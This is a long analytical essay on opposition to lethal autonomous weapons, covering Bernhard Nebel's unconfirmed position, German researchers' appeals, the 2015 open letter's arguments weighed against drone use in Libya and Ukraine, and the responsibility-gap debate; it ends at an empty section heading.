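# Bernhard Nebel and the opposition to lethal autonomous weapons

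## What is on record about Nebel and his German colleagues

Lethal autonomous weapons systems can select and kill people without a human deciding on each attack. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, and many AI researchers want an international ban. Bernhard Nebel, a German computer scientist who held a chair at the University of Freiburg until 2022, is among the scientists opposed to such weapons, though there is little public evidence of his own view. His Freiburg colleague Wolfram Burgard and the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German professional society for computer science, have stated their views publicly.

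### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), which AI and robotics researchers had announced in July 2015, gives examples of what does and does not count. An armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them is an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone is not, even if it takes off, navigates and lands on autopilot, because people make all the targeting decisions.

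The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, under which a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can step in. A system that attacks unless somebody presses a stop button in time therefore counts as autonomous.

Many opponents of these weapons want every attack to be under meaningful human control. Broadly, this means that a person must understand what the weapon is about to do, decide on the attack and be able to stop it. States and experts disagree on exactly what this requires, including how much time and information the person needs. Suppose a program marks a building as a target and an officer has ten seconds to approve the strike. The officer decides, so the weapon is not autonomous under the definition above. But if the officer cannot check who is in the building in that time, they have hardly understood the attack, and it is doubtful whether their control is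 meaningful.

SWP (2019), a research institute in Berlin that advises the German government and parliament, argued that a common EU position demanding human control could decisively influence the UN talks, and that proposals for what such control should look like would be better still. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment, has one chapter on the difference between autonomous, semi-autonomous and automated weapons and another on the quality of human control. In a parliamentary question that the German government answered in April 2026, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), members of the opposition party AfD described the UN's Group of Governmental Experts as still negotiating what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system.

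### Nebel's career

Nebel came to Freiburg in 1996, aged 40. According to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Nebel*, he had earned a degree in computer science in Hamburg in 1980 and a doctorate at Saarland University in 1989. He had also worked on AI projects at several universities, at IBM Germany and at the German Research Center for AI, and taught for three years in Ulm. In Freiburg he led the research group on the foundations of artificial intelligence until he retired in 2022.

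Nebel works mainly on knowledge representation and AI planning. Knowledge representation is the study of how to write down facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. In AI planning, a program receives the present situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and computes a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Much of Nebel's work concerns how hard such problems are for a computer. In a 2024 paper, for instance, he proved that finding collision-free routes for several agents through a network of one-way connections is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Results like this apply to both vehicles in a warehouse and groups of drones.

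He also built robots. His team CS Freiburg won the world championship in the mid-size league of RoboCup, an international robot football competition, in 1998, 2000 and 2001. The group developed an autonomous table football machine and took part in RoboCup's rescue competitions, where the task is to help after a disaster.

Nebel has been a member of the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, since 2009, and is a fellow of the American, European and international societies in his field. He was programme chair of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2001. Researchers launched the open letter of 2015 and a pledge of 2018 at later IJCAI conferences. Nebel belonged to the community from which the signatures came, which makes it plausible that he signed but does not prove it.

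### Evidence of Nebel's own position

Nebel has not been confirmed as a signatory of any appeal against autonomous weapons, and no article, interview or lecture has been found in which he states a view on them.

The earliest statement is a 2013 call in which computer scientists, engineers and roboticists demanded a ban on weapons "in which the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". The list published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) has 272 signatures from 37 countries. Several Germans signed, including Hans-Dieter Burkhard, who worked on AI and robotics at Humboldt University in Berlin, and the Bremen computer scientists Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Frieder Nake. Nebel did not sign, but this is weak evidence of indifference, because Burgard did not sign either and spoke out publicly against such weapons five years later.

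The open letter of 2015 drew far more support. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, an early copy of the letter, lists 15,178 signatures, 2,274 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. It names twelve prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Nebel is not one of the twelve, but he could be among the more than 2,200 other researchers who had signed by then, or among those who signed later, as the total has since risen to 34,378. A verified entry for Nebel would settle whether he signed. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the letter, marks a signature as verified if its staff have been in direct contact with the signatory or the person has publicly declared the signature. Other names go through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a member of staff.

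Three years later, more than 2,400 individuals and 150 companies and organisations pledged not to help develop, build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else who did, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). For a researcher, this goes further than calling for a ban because it restricts the signatory's own work whatever governments decide. One of the organisations was the European Association for AI, which had elected Nebel a fellow in 2001 under an earlier name. However, an association can sign without asking its fellows, so its signature does not count as Nebel's.

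*To Make the World a Better Place* (Ragni, 2015), a four-page interview with Nebel in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the German journal for AI research, appeared in the same year as the open letter. It is the most obvious place to look for a statement in his own words. The title expresses a hope for the field as a whole and is not evidence of Nebel's position, because it would suit both an opponent of military AI and a researcher who had never given weapons much thought.

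His scientific papers do not contain one either. In the University of Freiburg's list of his publications, none of the titles from 2018 to 2024 concerns weapons. Some concern machine ethics, the attempt to give computer programs rules for moral judgment. In 2017 he, Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen presented HERA, a software library that lets a robot assess a situation under several ethical principles. He, Lindner and Robert Mattmüller later extended such judgments from single actions to whole plans. This work does not show what he thinks about weapons, since someone who formalises moral principles may come to trust machines with more decisions or may learn how much the formal version leaves out.

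### Wolfram Burgard and the KAIST letter

Burgard's position, by contrast, is on record in his own words. He became professor for autonomous intelligent systems at Freiburg in 1999 and is one of the best-known researchers on mobile robots. He won the Leibniz Prize of the German Research Foundation, and in 2018 he was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He and Nebel worked together for years and built, among other things, a service robot that people with severe paralysis can direct by thought through a brain–computer interface.

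In spring 2018 Burgard and 56 other AI researchers wrote an open letter to the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading technical university in South Korea. KAIST had opened a joint research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The researchers asked KAIST to stop working with the company on autonomous weapons, and said they would boycott the institute until its president promised that it would not develop any without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, did so within days, and the researchers called off the boycott. The letter had some effect, but the promise covered only one kind of weapon and KAIST kept its centre for military AI. A university that depends on foreign partners is also easier to influence with a boycott than an arms company or a defence ministry.

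Burgard explained his reasons in the University of Freiburg's *Preventing Autonomous Combat Robots*. AI could improve people's lives, he said, and "must not be abused for military purposes". Taken literally, this rules out much more than autonomous weapons, including software that plans an army's supplies. The rest of the statement concerns only drones and combat robots that choose and fight their targets without human influence. Burgard said he would expressly welcome negotiations that could lead to outlawing them. At the time, states were debating whether to open such negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty.

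Burgard also said that researchers like himself face a dual-use problem, which he regards as common to all developments in AI. The technology that lets a car perceive its surroundings with sensors and find its own way could make traffic safer, but it could also steer a tank. He thinks researchers should "draw a clear line" between the uses of their technology they support and those they reject. Such a line governs what researchers say and whom they work with, but it has less effect once a method is published, because anyone can then use it. This may be why Burgard also wanted an international agreement.

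In its account of the KAIST letter the university mentions only Burgard. Whether Nebel was one of the other 56 signatories is unconfirmed.

### The appeal of November 2021

After the federal election of September 2021, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal FDP negotiated a coalition. One open question was whether the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, should get armed drones. On 1 November, researchers in AI and computer science published an appeal to the party leaders and negotiators. The initiative came mainly from scientists at the University of Oxford.

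The full text is in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021). FIfF is a German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. It is independent of the GI, and several of its members were among the first to sign. The researchers made three demands:

- Germany should not arm the Bundeswehr's drones.
- It should work for an immediate stop to the spread of armed drones.
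- It should work for an *Ächtung* of both armed drones and autonomous weapon systems.

*Ächtung* is the usual German word for outlawing a weapon internationally. Politicians use it for both a binding treaty ban and weaker forms of condemnation, so a demand for *Ächtung* could mean either. The English title given in KHM's *Stop the arming of drones for the Bundeswehr* uses "outlaw", which is closer to a ban.

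The researchers wrote that a human being is only a long list of numbers to a machine, which does not understand the value of a life. They added that current algorithms can be unreliable, faulty and opaque in real situations, and often reinforce social prejudice. They also feared that an incident or a false alarm could set off an autonomous system and start an escalation that nobody could stop. They cited a UN report on Libya as a sign that the danger was near. A drone had probably carried out a fully autonomous attack there, though the UN could not confirm it.

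The researchers' most distinctive argument was that every modern remotely piloted armed drone is only a software update away from being a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that nobody could prove the change had taken place. The aircraft, camera and missile stay the same whether the command to fire comes from a pilot over a radio link or from the program on board, so an inspector who looks at the drone cannot tell which it is. It is much easier to check whether a drone carries weapons at all. The researchers concluded that states should draw the line at arming drones, which governments can decide on and others can monitor, and should not wait for a slow and hidden growth of autonomy.

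This is a strong argument about verification, but its description of the engineering needs a qualification. Updating a drone to fire at whatever moves is a far smaller task than updating it to tell a soldier from a civilian. The researchers' own remarks on unreliable algorithms support this qualification. A modest version of their claim still holds, because the update would produce an autonomous weapon, though possibly a very bad one, and a government in a desperate war might use it anyway.

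The appeal's remedy is easier to criticize than its diagnosis, because it would deny the armed forces a weapon that people control in order to prevent one that they do not. The researchers cited the open letter of 2015 as evidence that thousands of colleagues shared their rejection of autonomous weapons, but that letter expressly excludes remotely piloted drones. A scientist could sign it and still think that the Bundeswehr should have armed drones, so even a confirmed signature by Nebel from 2015 would not show what he thought of the appeal in 2021. FIfF printed the appeal without the signatories' names, and whether Nebel signed it is also unconfirmed.

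### The position of the Gesellschaft für Informatik

The GI has also called for an *Ächtung* (outlawing) in its own name, on narrower terms. Christina Claß, a professor of computer science in Jena, recounted the steps in *Link zu dem in den Medien diskutierten Offenen Brief*, a message to members that she wrote during the war in Ukraine as spokesperson of the GI's section for computing and society. In 2019 her section and the section for AI published a joint statement, which the GI announced as a demand for an *Ächtung* of lethal autonomous weapons under international law. Before the 2021 election, the GI made "Ächtung tödlicher autonomer Waffensysteme" (the outlawing of lethal autonomous weapon systems) one of its positions. Claß noted that the new coalition then put this aim into its coalition agreement.

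The AI section (FBKI, its German abbreviation) followed with its own statement in November 2021, the month of the appeal on armed drones. The section's list of public statements, *Statements of the Chapter*, gives the title as "AI experts and scientists against autonomous lethal weapon systems". All three GI titles refer to lethal autonomous weapons and none to remotely piloted drones, which puts the society closer to the international letter of 2015 than to the appeal that FIfF members supported.

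The addition of "under international law" in 2019 matters because *Ächtung* is ambiguous. The longer wording points to a rule that binds states, while the 2021 election position uses *Ächtung* alone, which could also mean a political declaration. Claß did not discuss this difference. She was concerned that people under threat are easily tempted by the promise of simple, safe and quick technical solutions, and she thought computer scientists had a particular duty to speak up because they know how prone to error technology is.

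The society's position is at most indirect evidence of Nebel's own. He was close to the German AI community that the section represents and chaired its annual conference in 1997. But a professional body can adopt a statement without polling its members, and neither Claß nor the section's list connects him with any of the three.

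## The 2015 open letter and the arms race argument

The 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would soon be possible, that states would race to build them, and that the weapons would then spread to terrorists and dictators. It called for a ban to prevent this. The wars in Libya and Ukraine have since provided evidence about much of the forecast.

### Release and signatures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, presented the letter on 28 July 2015 at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. Russell was one of its main authors. Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had helped organise the letter. States had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva that April, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped the letter would "help move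 the UN talks along".

When the letter was released, over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other people had signed it, according to Elektor Magazine's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015). Two days later, over 2,400 researchers and almost 14,000 others had signed, as Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye reported in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015). By 15 January 2016, the figures were 3,037 and more than 17,000, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The researchers' share of signatories fell from about half at the release to about 15% six months later. The later total of 34,378 on the Future of Life Institute's page does not separate the two groups.

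Fourteen current or former presidents of AI and robotics organisations signed the letter, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Whether Nebel signed is unconfirmed. The press mostly wrote about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* drew attention instead to Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Both supported a ban on these weapons, although they had complained that exaggerated fears of AI were harming their field.

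### The wording of the ban

The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Read literally, this covers only weapons that are autonomous, offensive and beyond meaningful human control. The researchers defined only "autonomous". Walsh explained that they were deliberately imprecise to leave diplomats room to bargain.

The researchers give an armed quadcopter that hunts people as an example of what they want to ban. If an operator watches the video and can call off each attack, the quadcopter still counts as autonomous but may not be "beyond" meaningful human control, so the ban might not cover some weapons of this kind. *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018), the most detailed critique of the letter, noted that the researchers had taken their definition from a 2012 US directive and left out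 its sentence on weapons with a human supervisor.

A ship's missile defence, such as the Phalanx gun, can scan for incoming missiles and fire at them on its own, but a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons would exempt it. Russell said that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, "as they don't kill anyone". Kreowski and Lye considered the exemption a mistake, because defensive autonomous weapons raise the same problems and many weapons can serve both purposes. They are right about the wording, because a quadcopter that kills anybody who approaches an army base defends the base but still attacks people. Russell's reason would better support a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people than a ban on offensive ones.

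The letter exempts cruise missiles because people choose their targets. The Israeli Harpy, a drone developed in the 1980s, is harder to classify. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dives at any air-defence radar it detects. Its users choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. For Ganascia and colleagues, the essential change is that soldiers used to aim at a target, whereas the users of an autonomous weapon describe it in advance by a rule. By this test, armies had autonomous weapons decades before the letter, and Walsh conceded that one could argue they were "already here".

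Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to avoid working on such weapons. Russell thought a researcher could develop AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's AI attack, and still argue for a ban without contradiction.

### The steps of the argument

The researchers' main argument has four steps:

1. States could deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
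3. The weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so armies will mass-produce them cheaply, and sooner or later terrorists, dictators and warlords will get them.
4. A ban can prevent this, as international agreements did with chemical and biological weapons.

The researchers called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap rifle used in wars all over the world. They also thought the weapons were ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

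### Whether the weapons were feasible

Ganascia and colleagues doubted the first step because they did not see how a machine could recognise the right targets. In many wars, fighters wear no uniforms. If people cannot tell from a photograph whether children are soldiers or playing at war, nobody can train a program to tell from the same photograph. Ganascia and colleagues expected such difficulties to delay the weapons, perhaps indefinitely.

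The first reported use of an autonomous weapon came from Libya. In 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli used Turkish equipment to pursue the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted these troops down, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that can steer itself by machine vision or be flown manually. The panel did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating on its own. An article from The Verge, reprinted in a teaching case by Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that the panel had left open whether the attacks took place without a connection. Howitzers and rockets were also firing at these troops, which makes the casualties harder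 to attribute. A weapon capable of autonomous attack was therefore probably on a battlefield five years after the letter, but nobody has shown that it attacked autonomously.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Russian V2U, a small drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch. An onboard computer runs a neural network that picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar concluded that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

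She also reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. This is weaker evidence because V2Us still had modems in the following months, so an operator may have given the order.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found a commercial Nvidia minicomputer where they expected an antenna, according to an Al Jazeera report reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post, *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026). The drone was probably looking for propane tanks. Somebody had set the type of target and may have chosen the area, but the drone found the tanks and attacked by itself.

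Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts considered these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. They may not have been, given Bondar's findings from 2025. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) also reported V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

Most AI in the war does less than this. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes AI in Ukrainian defence technology as still mainly human-in-the-loop. The usual form is terminal guidance, in which an operator picks the target and the drone flies the last stretch itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Trench Art, terminal guidance became widespread on small quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In *Ukraine war speeding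 lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will be fighting within a few years.

The researchers' predicted timing was only just right, since about ten years passed between the letter and the V2Us without modems. Recognition is hard, as their critics said. The V2U relies on contrast, shape and motion, and there is no sign that it can tell a soldier from a civilian. Russia kept using it anyway, despite the civilian casualties.

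### Whether one country's weapons start a race

The war also suggests a mechanism for the second step. Most small drones depend on a radio link, so both armies learned to jam it. One response was terminal guidance, and a further one was to remove the modem, which leaves no signal to jam. A side that does not keep up loses more of its drones. Kreowski and Lye had suspected in 2015 that autonomous weapons might be useless against an equally advanced enemy. In Ukraine, they became more valuable against such an enemy because it was good at jamming.

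This race is between two countries at war, which isn't enough to show a global one. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reported that the United States and China were spending billions to be first with such weapons. In Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026), Serhii Kupriienko, head of the Ukrainian drone company Swarmer, said Europeans should be frightened by how quickly a middling army had learned to strike precisely at long range, because others could do the same. He has an interest in selling drones, but governments that accept his warning have a reason to arm before they know what their rivals are doing. The second step is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't support calling it "virtually inevitable".

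A government may also want these weapons to spare its own soldiers, even without a rival. The researchers mentioned this in half a sentence, replied that fewer casualties would make it easier to go to war, and moved on too quickly to the arms race. Their reply has little force for Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and did not choose the war. Its drones have helped offset Russia's advantage in manpower, and its ground robots bring supplies and evacuate the wounded.

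A ban on autonomous weapons would still let robots save most of the soldiers' lives they save now. People fully control the supply and evacuation robots, and the letter's proposed ban excludes remotely piloted drones. Drones can also get much of the protection against jamming without choosing their own targets. The Ukrainian TFL-1 module, for example, takes over only after a person has selected the target, and its manufacturer says it makes a hit four times more likely. The loss of life from a ban would be greater where an army has too few operators, or where jamming cuts the link before anyone can see a target.

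### Cheap weapons and who gets them

Ganascia and colleagues saw a conflict between the second and third steps. If major powers alone can afford to develop autonomous weapons, the weapons will be too expensive to spread, much as nuclear weapons led to an arms race but stayed with a few countries. If the weapons are cheap, they do not depend on a major power. The conflict disappears if development is expensive but copying is cheap, as is common with software. The critics themselves noted that civilian computer companies were already ahead of the arms industry.

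Russia's drones are evidence of this. The V2U uses an Nvidia module, a Chinese circuit board, Chinese motors and batteries, and the object-recognition network YOLOv5. In Russia, Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer found in Zaporizhzhia, but buyers can get it through resale markets. Bondar counted 705 components relevant to AI across Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from US companies.

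Volunteers working in garages first built another Russian drone, the Molniya, and the state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000. The Lancet, an older drone with similar capabilities, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. An operator still picks the Molniya's target, so its price is only a rough guide to the price of an autonomous drone, which needs a more powerful computer.

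AI also saves money because fewer drones miss. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which Bondar found that AI-guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Even if AI doubled the price of each drone, two drones with it would cost half as much as eight without it.

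The forecast that the weapons would reach terrorists and warlords has less support. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed drones, up from three in 2010, but this count is of states and isn't limited to autonomous drones. The Kargu-2 reached Libya's civil war despite a UN arms embargo, but Turkey had supplied it to a government. Mark Gubrud, an American scholar who signed the letter, thought the danger from small groups was exaggerated and worried mainly about the great powers' stockpiles.

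Ganascia and colleagues also questioned whether autonomous weapons are "ideal" for massacres, since people who commit massacres rarely care about precision. But they overlooked that the weapons would also appeal to a dictator because they reduce his need for soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

### Whether a ban can work

The researchers compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Ganascia and colleagues objected that German and French chemists had developed mustard gas and phosgene in the First World War, and that the ban grew out of public horror at their use. This objection corrects a flattering picture of science but barely weakens the argument, because the researchers claimed only that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the agreements, and a ban can work regardless of who first wanted it.

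The history is more troubling in another way, because the horror came before the ban, and the researchers wanted to ban autonomous weapons before any horror. Walsh's example of blinding lasers fits better, because states banned them in 1995, before armies had adopted them. According to Walsh, no arms company sells them. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers, whereas autonomy solves the problem of jamming.

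Verification is a greater difficulty. Inspectors can look for the substance in a chemical weapon, but autonomy is a matter of programming. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The German appeal of 2021 made much the same point about armed drones in general. In Ukraine, however, investigators identified autonomous drones from wreckage that contained no modem or antenna, since a drone without them cannot have had a pilot. This method works only after an attack, and a government could hide its violation by leaving the antenna on.

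Because the technology has civilian uses, a country could easily prepare to violate a ban. No treaty could ban the minicomputers and recognition software in the V2U without also harming ordinary industry. A ban on only the weapons themselves would not affect civilian AI, but any country with a drone industry could break it at short notice.

Some states would also refuse to join. Popular Science replied that a ban would at least give other governments political options against those who used the weapons anyway. That would help, but only modestly against a country like Russia, which is already at war and under sanctions. Kreowski and Lye agreed with the call for a UN ban but did not think it would be enough alone. They wanted a second appeal, addressed to the people who develop weapons, because armies cannot use a technology that nobody builds for them. The Molniya began in volunteers' garages,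 which suggests that such an appeal would not reach everyone in wartime.

The last of the four steps is the weakest. A treaty could still slow the spread by keeping large arms companies out of the market and by making the weapons disreputable, but it probably could not have prevented the drones of the war in Ukraine. Walsh told Al Jazeera, in *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare*, that "these technologies are here to stay". He was speaking about AI in war generally, so he was not withdrawing his support for the ban.

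### Reputation and the arguments the researchers left out

The researchers also made an argument that does not depend on an arms race. They wrote that most of their colleagues have no interest in building AI weapons and do not want others to tarnish the field by doing so, because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. This explains why people who disliked alarm about AI might sign the letter, but it gives a defence ministry little reason to give up a useful weapon. The researchers offered no evidence about what most of their colleagues wanted, and Ganascia and colleagues objected that the letter could not represent the whole field.

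The researchers did not argue from accountability, meaning who is responsible for a wrongful death, or from proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Ganascia and colleagues were surprised that the letter left out proportionality, because nobody knows how to turn this rule into precise criteria for a program, and the point would have strengthened the case for a ban. The arms race argument would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. So although the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia support the letter's forecast that such weapons would come, its arguments do not cover what was wrong with that attack.

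## Accountability and proportionality as reasons for a ban

A Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, apparently without anyone having chosen the target. Critics of autonomous weapons object that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths in such an attack, and that nobody weighs the danger to civilians against the military value of the target.

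*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separated contingent worries about autonomous weapons, such as proliferation and abuse by governments, from the stronger claim that using them is wrong in principle. The arms race argument is a contingent worry. The argument from responsibility is the best-known attempt to show that using the weapons would be wrong even if they never spread.

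### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between different actions. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the manufacturer to the user along with the manual. The user is then responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw.

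Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can respond to blame by pointing out that the system had changed its own settings since delivery. A machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so nobody could have removed them all beforehand. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly blamed.

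Most of his examples are civilian, and he mentioned missile targeting systems only in passing. He did not call for a ban. He thought society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to adapt its laws and moral practice to them.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly face one here:

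1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.

It follows that using such weapons is unethical. Sparrow based the first premise on respect. He wrote that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He added the practical reason that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. He accepted that nobody is at fault in some accidents, and held that a weapon breaks the rule only if such cases are typical of it.

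If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyers take on the risk. The more a weapon learns from experience, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compared the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

Sparrow found the commander harder to excuse. A commander who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible for the resulting deaths. Sparrow accepted that the commander would likewise be responsible for an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thought a more advanced weapon would make its own decisions, which the commander's orders would influence but not determine, so at some point it would become unfair to blame the commander.

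Sparrow held that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer. If it could suffer as people do, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and sending it to war would spare nobody. People do blame machines, however. Lindner, in *Felix Lindner Publications*, summarises a 2018 pilot study in which he and Hanna Stellmach showed 80 people a video of a robot explaining its decision in a moral dilemma. Those who did not know the dilemma blamed the robot more when it sounded unsure. But people can blame a robot in a questionnaire without thinking that a court could punish it, so the study does not refute Sparrow.

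Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for some time. But he expected armies to abandon the requirement as battles became faster and enemies attacked the radio links, and the war in Ukraine has shown that he was right about attacks on the links. He also noted that a pilot who fires at an aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile depends on the system's judgment. A version of the gap can therefore remain even when a person makes the final decision.

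### Who could answer for the deaths

Sparrow's argument does not apply to the drones now in use. Somebody had apparently set the drone in Zaporizhzhia to look for propane tanks, so an attack on a petrol station with civilians present was foreseeable. Whoever ordered the launch is responsible, by Sparrow's own comparison with artillery.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, rejected the premise about the commander for more advanced weapons too. Sparrow had compared them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller replied that Joseph Kony, leader of the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, and his lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the group's child soldiers, because they armed the children and led them into battle. Anyone who gives a deadly task to someone not competent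 to perform it is responsible for the result. The comparison works against Sparrow, since a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can still decide not to launch it.

It may also be a mistake to look for one culprit. Schulzke argued in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. This is an objection to the premises about programmers and commanders together, because several people can each bear part of the responsibility even if none of them controlled the whole outcome.

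Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person in a prestigious office could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does, even without any other connection to its actions. They accept that nobody is responsible by default and try to fill the gap with a volunteer. Because the volunteer has consented, this would address Sparrow's worry about treating an officer unfairly. It would do less for the victims' relatives, who want to know why somebody died and would learn only who had agreed to take responsibility.

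States can also be held responsible for the deaths. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. This reply challenges the first premise's assumption that an individual must be responsible. But it secures compensation at best, since a state cannot go to prison, and a state that is winning a war may refuse to pay.

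Simpson and Müller's most radical reply was that a just war does not require someone to blame for every wrongful death. They argued that if a bridge built to a reasonable standard collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because protecting against every conceivable flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. An autonomous weapon, they argued, could likewise meet a reasonable standard of reliability and still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. Its owners might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for rare side effects.

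The bridge comparison is less convincing than the one with Kony because the people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the civilians a weapon endangers usually live in the enemy's country. Simpson and Müller answered this objection with an argument about risk, which is also relevant to whether machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers.

Oimann (2022), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, mapped a debate about the responsibility gap that is still unsettled. According to Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, part of the disagreement repeats a dispute, older than AI, about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment and blame. Someone who thinks responsibility mainly means owing an explanation or compensation will find the gap easier to close than someone who thinks it requires a person to resent.

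With today's weapons, the harder problem is proving who was responsible. Investigators can at least look for the pilot of a remotely piloted drone. For a drone without a radio link, they have to find out who set the type of target, who chose the area and who approved the launch, and these may be different people in different units. This difficulty is a reason to demand records and clear lines of command, and it supports a ban only if armies cannot or will not provide them.

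### Distinction and proportionality

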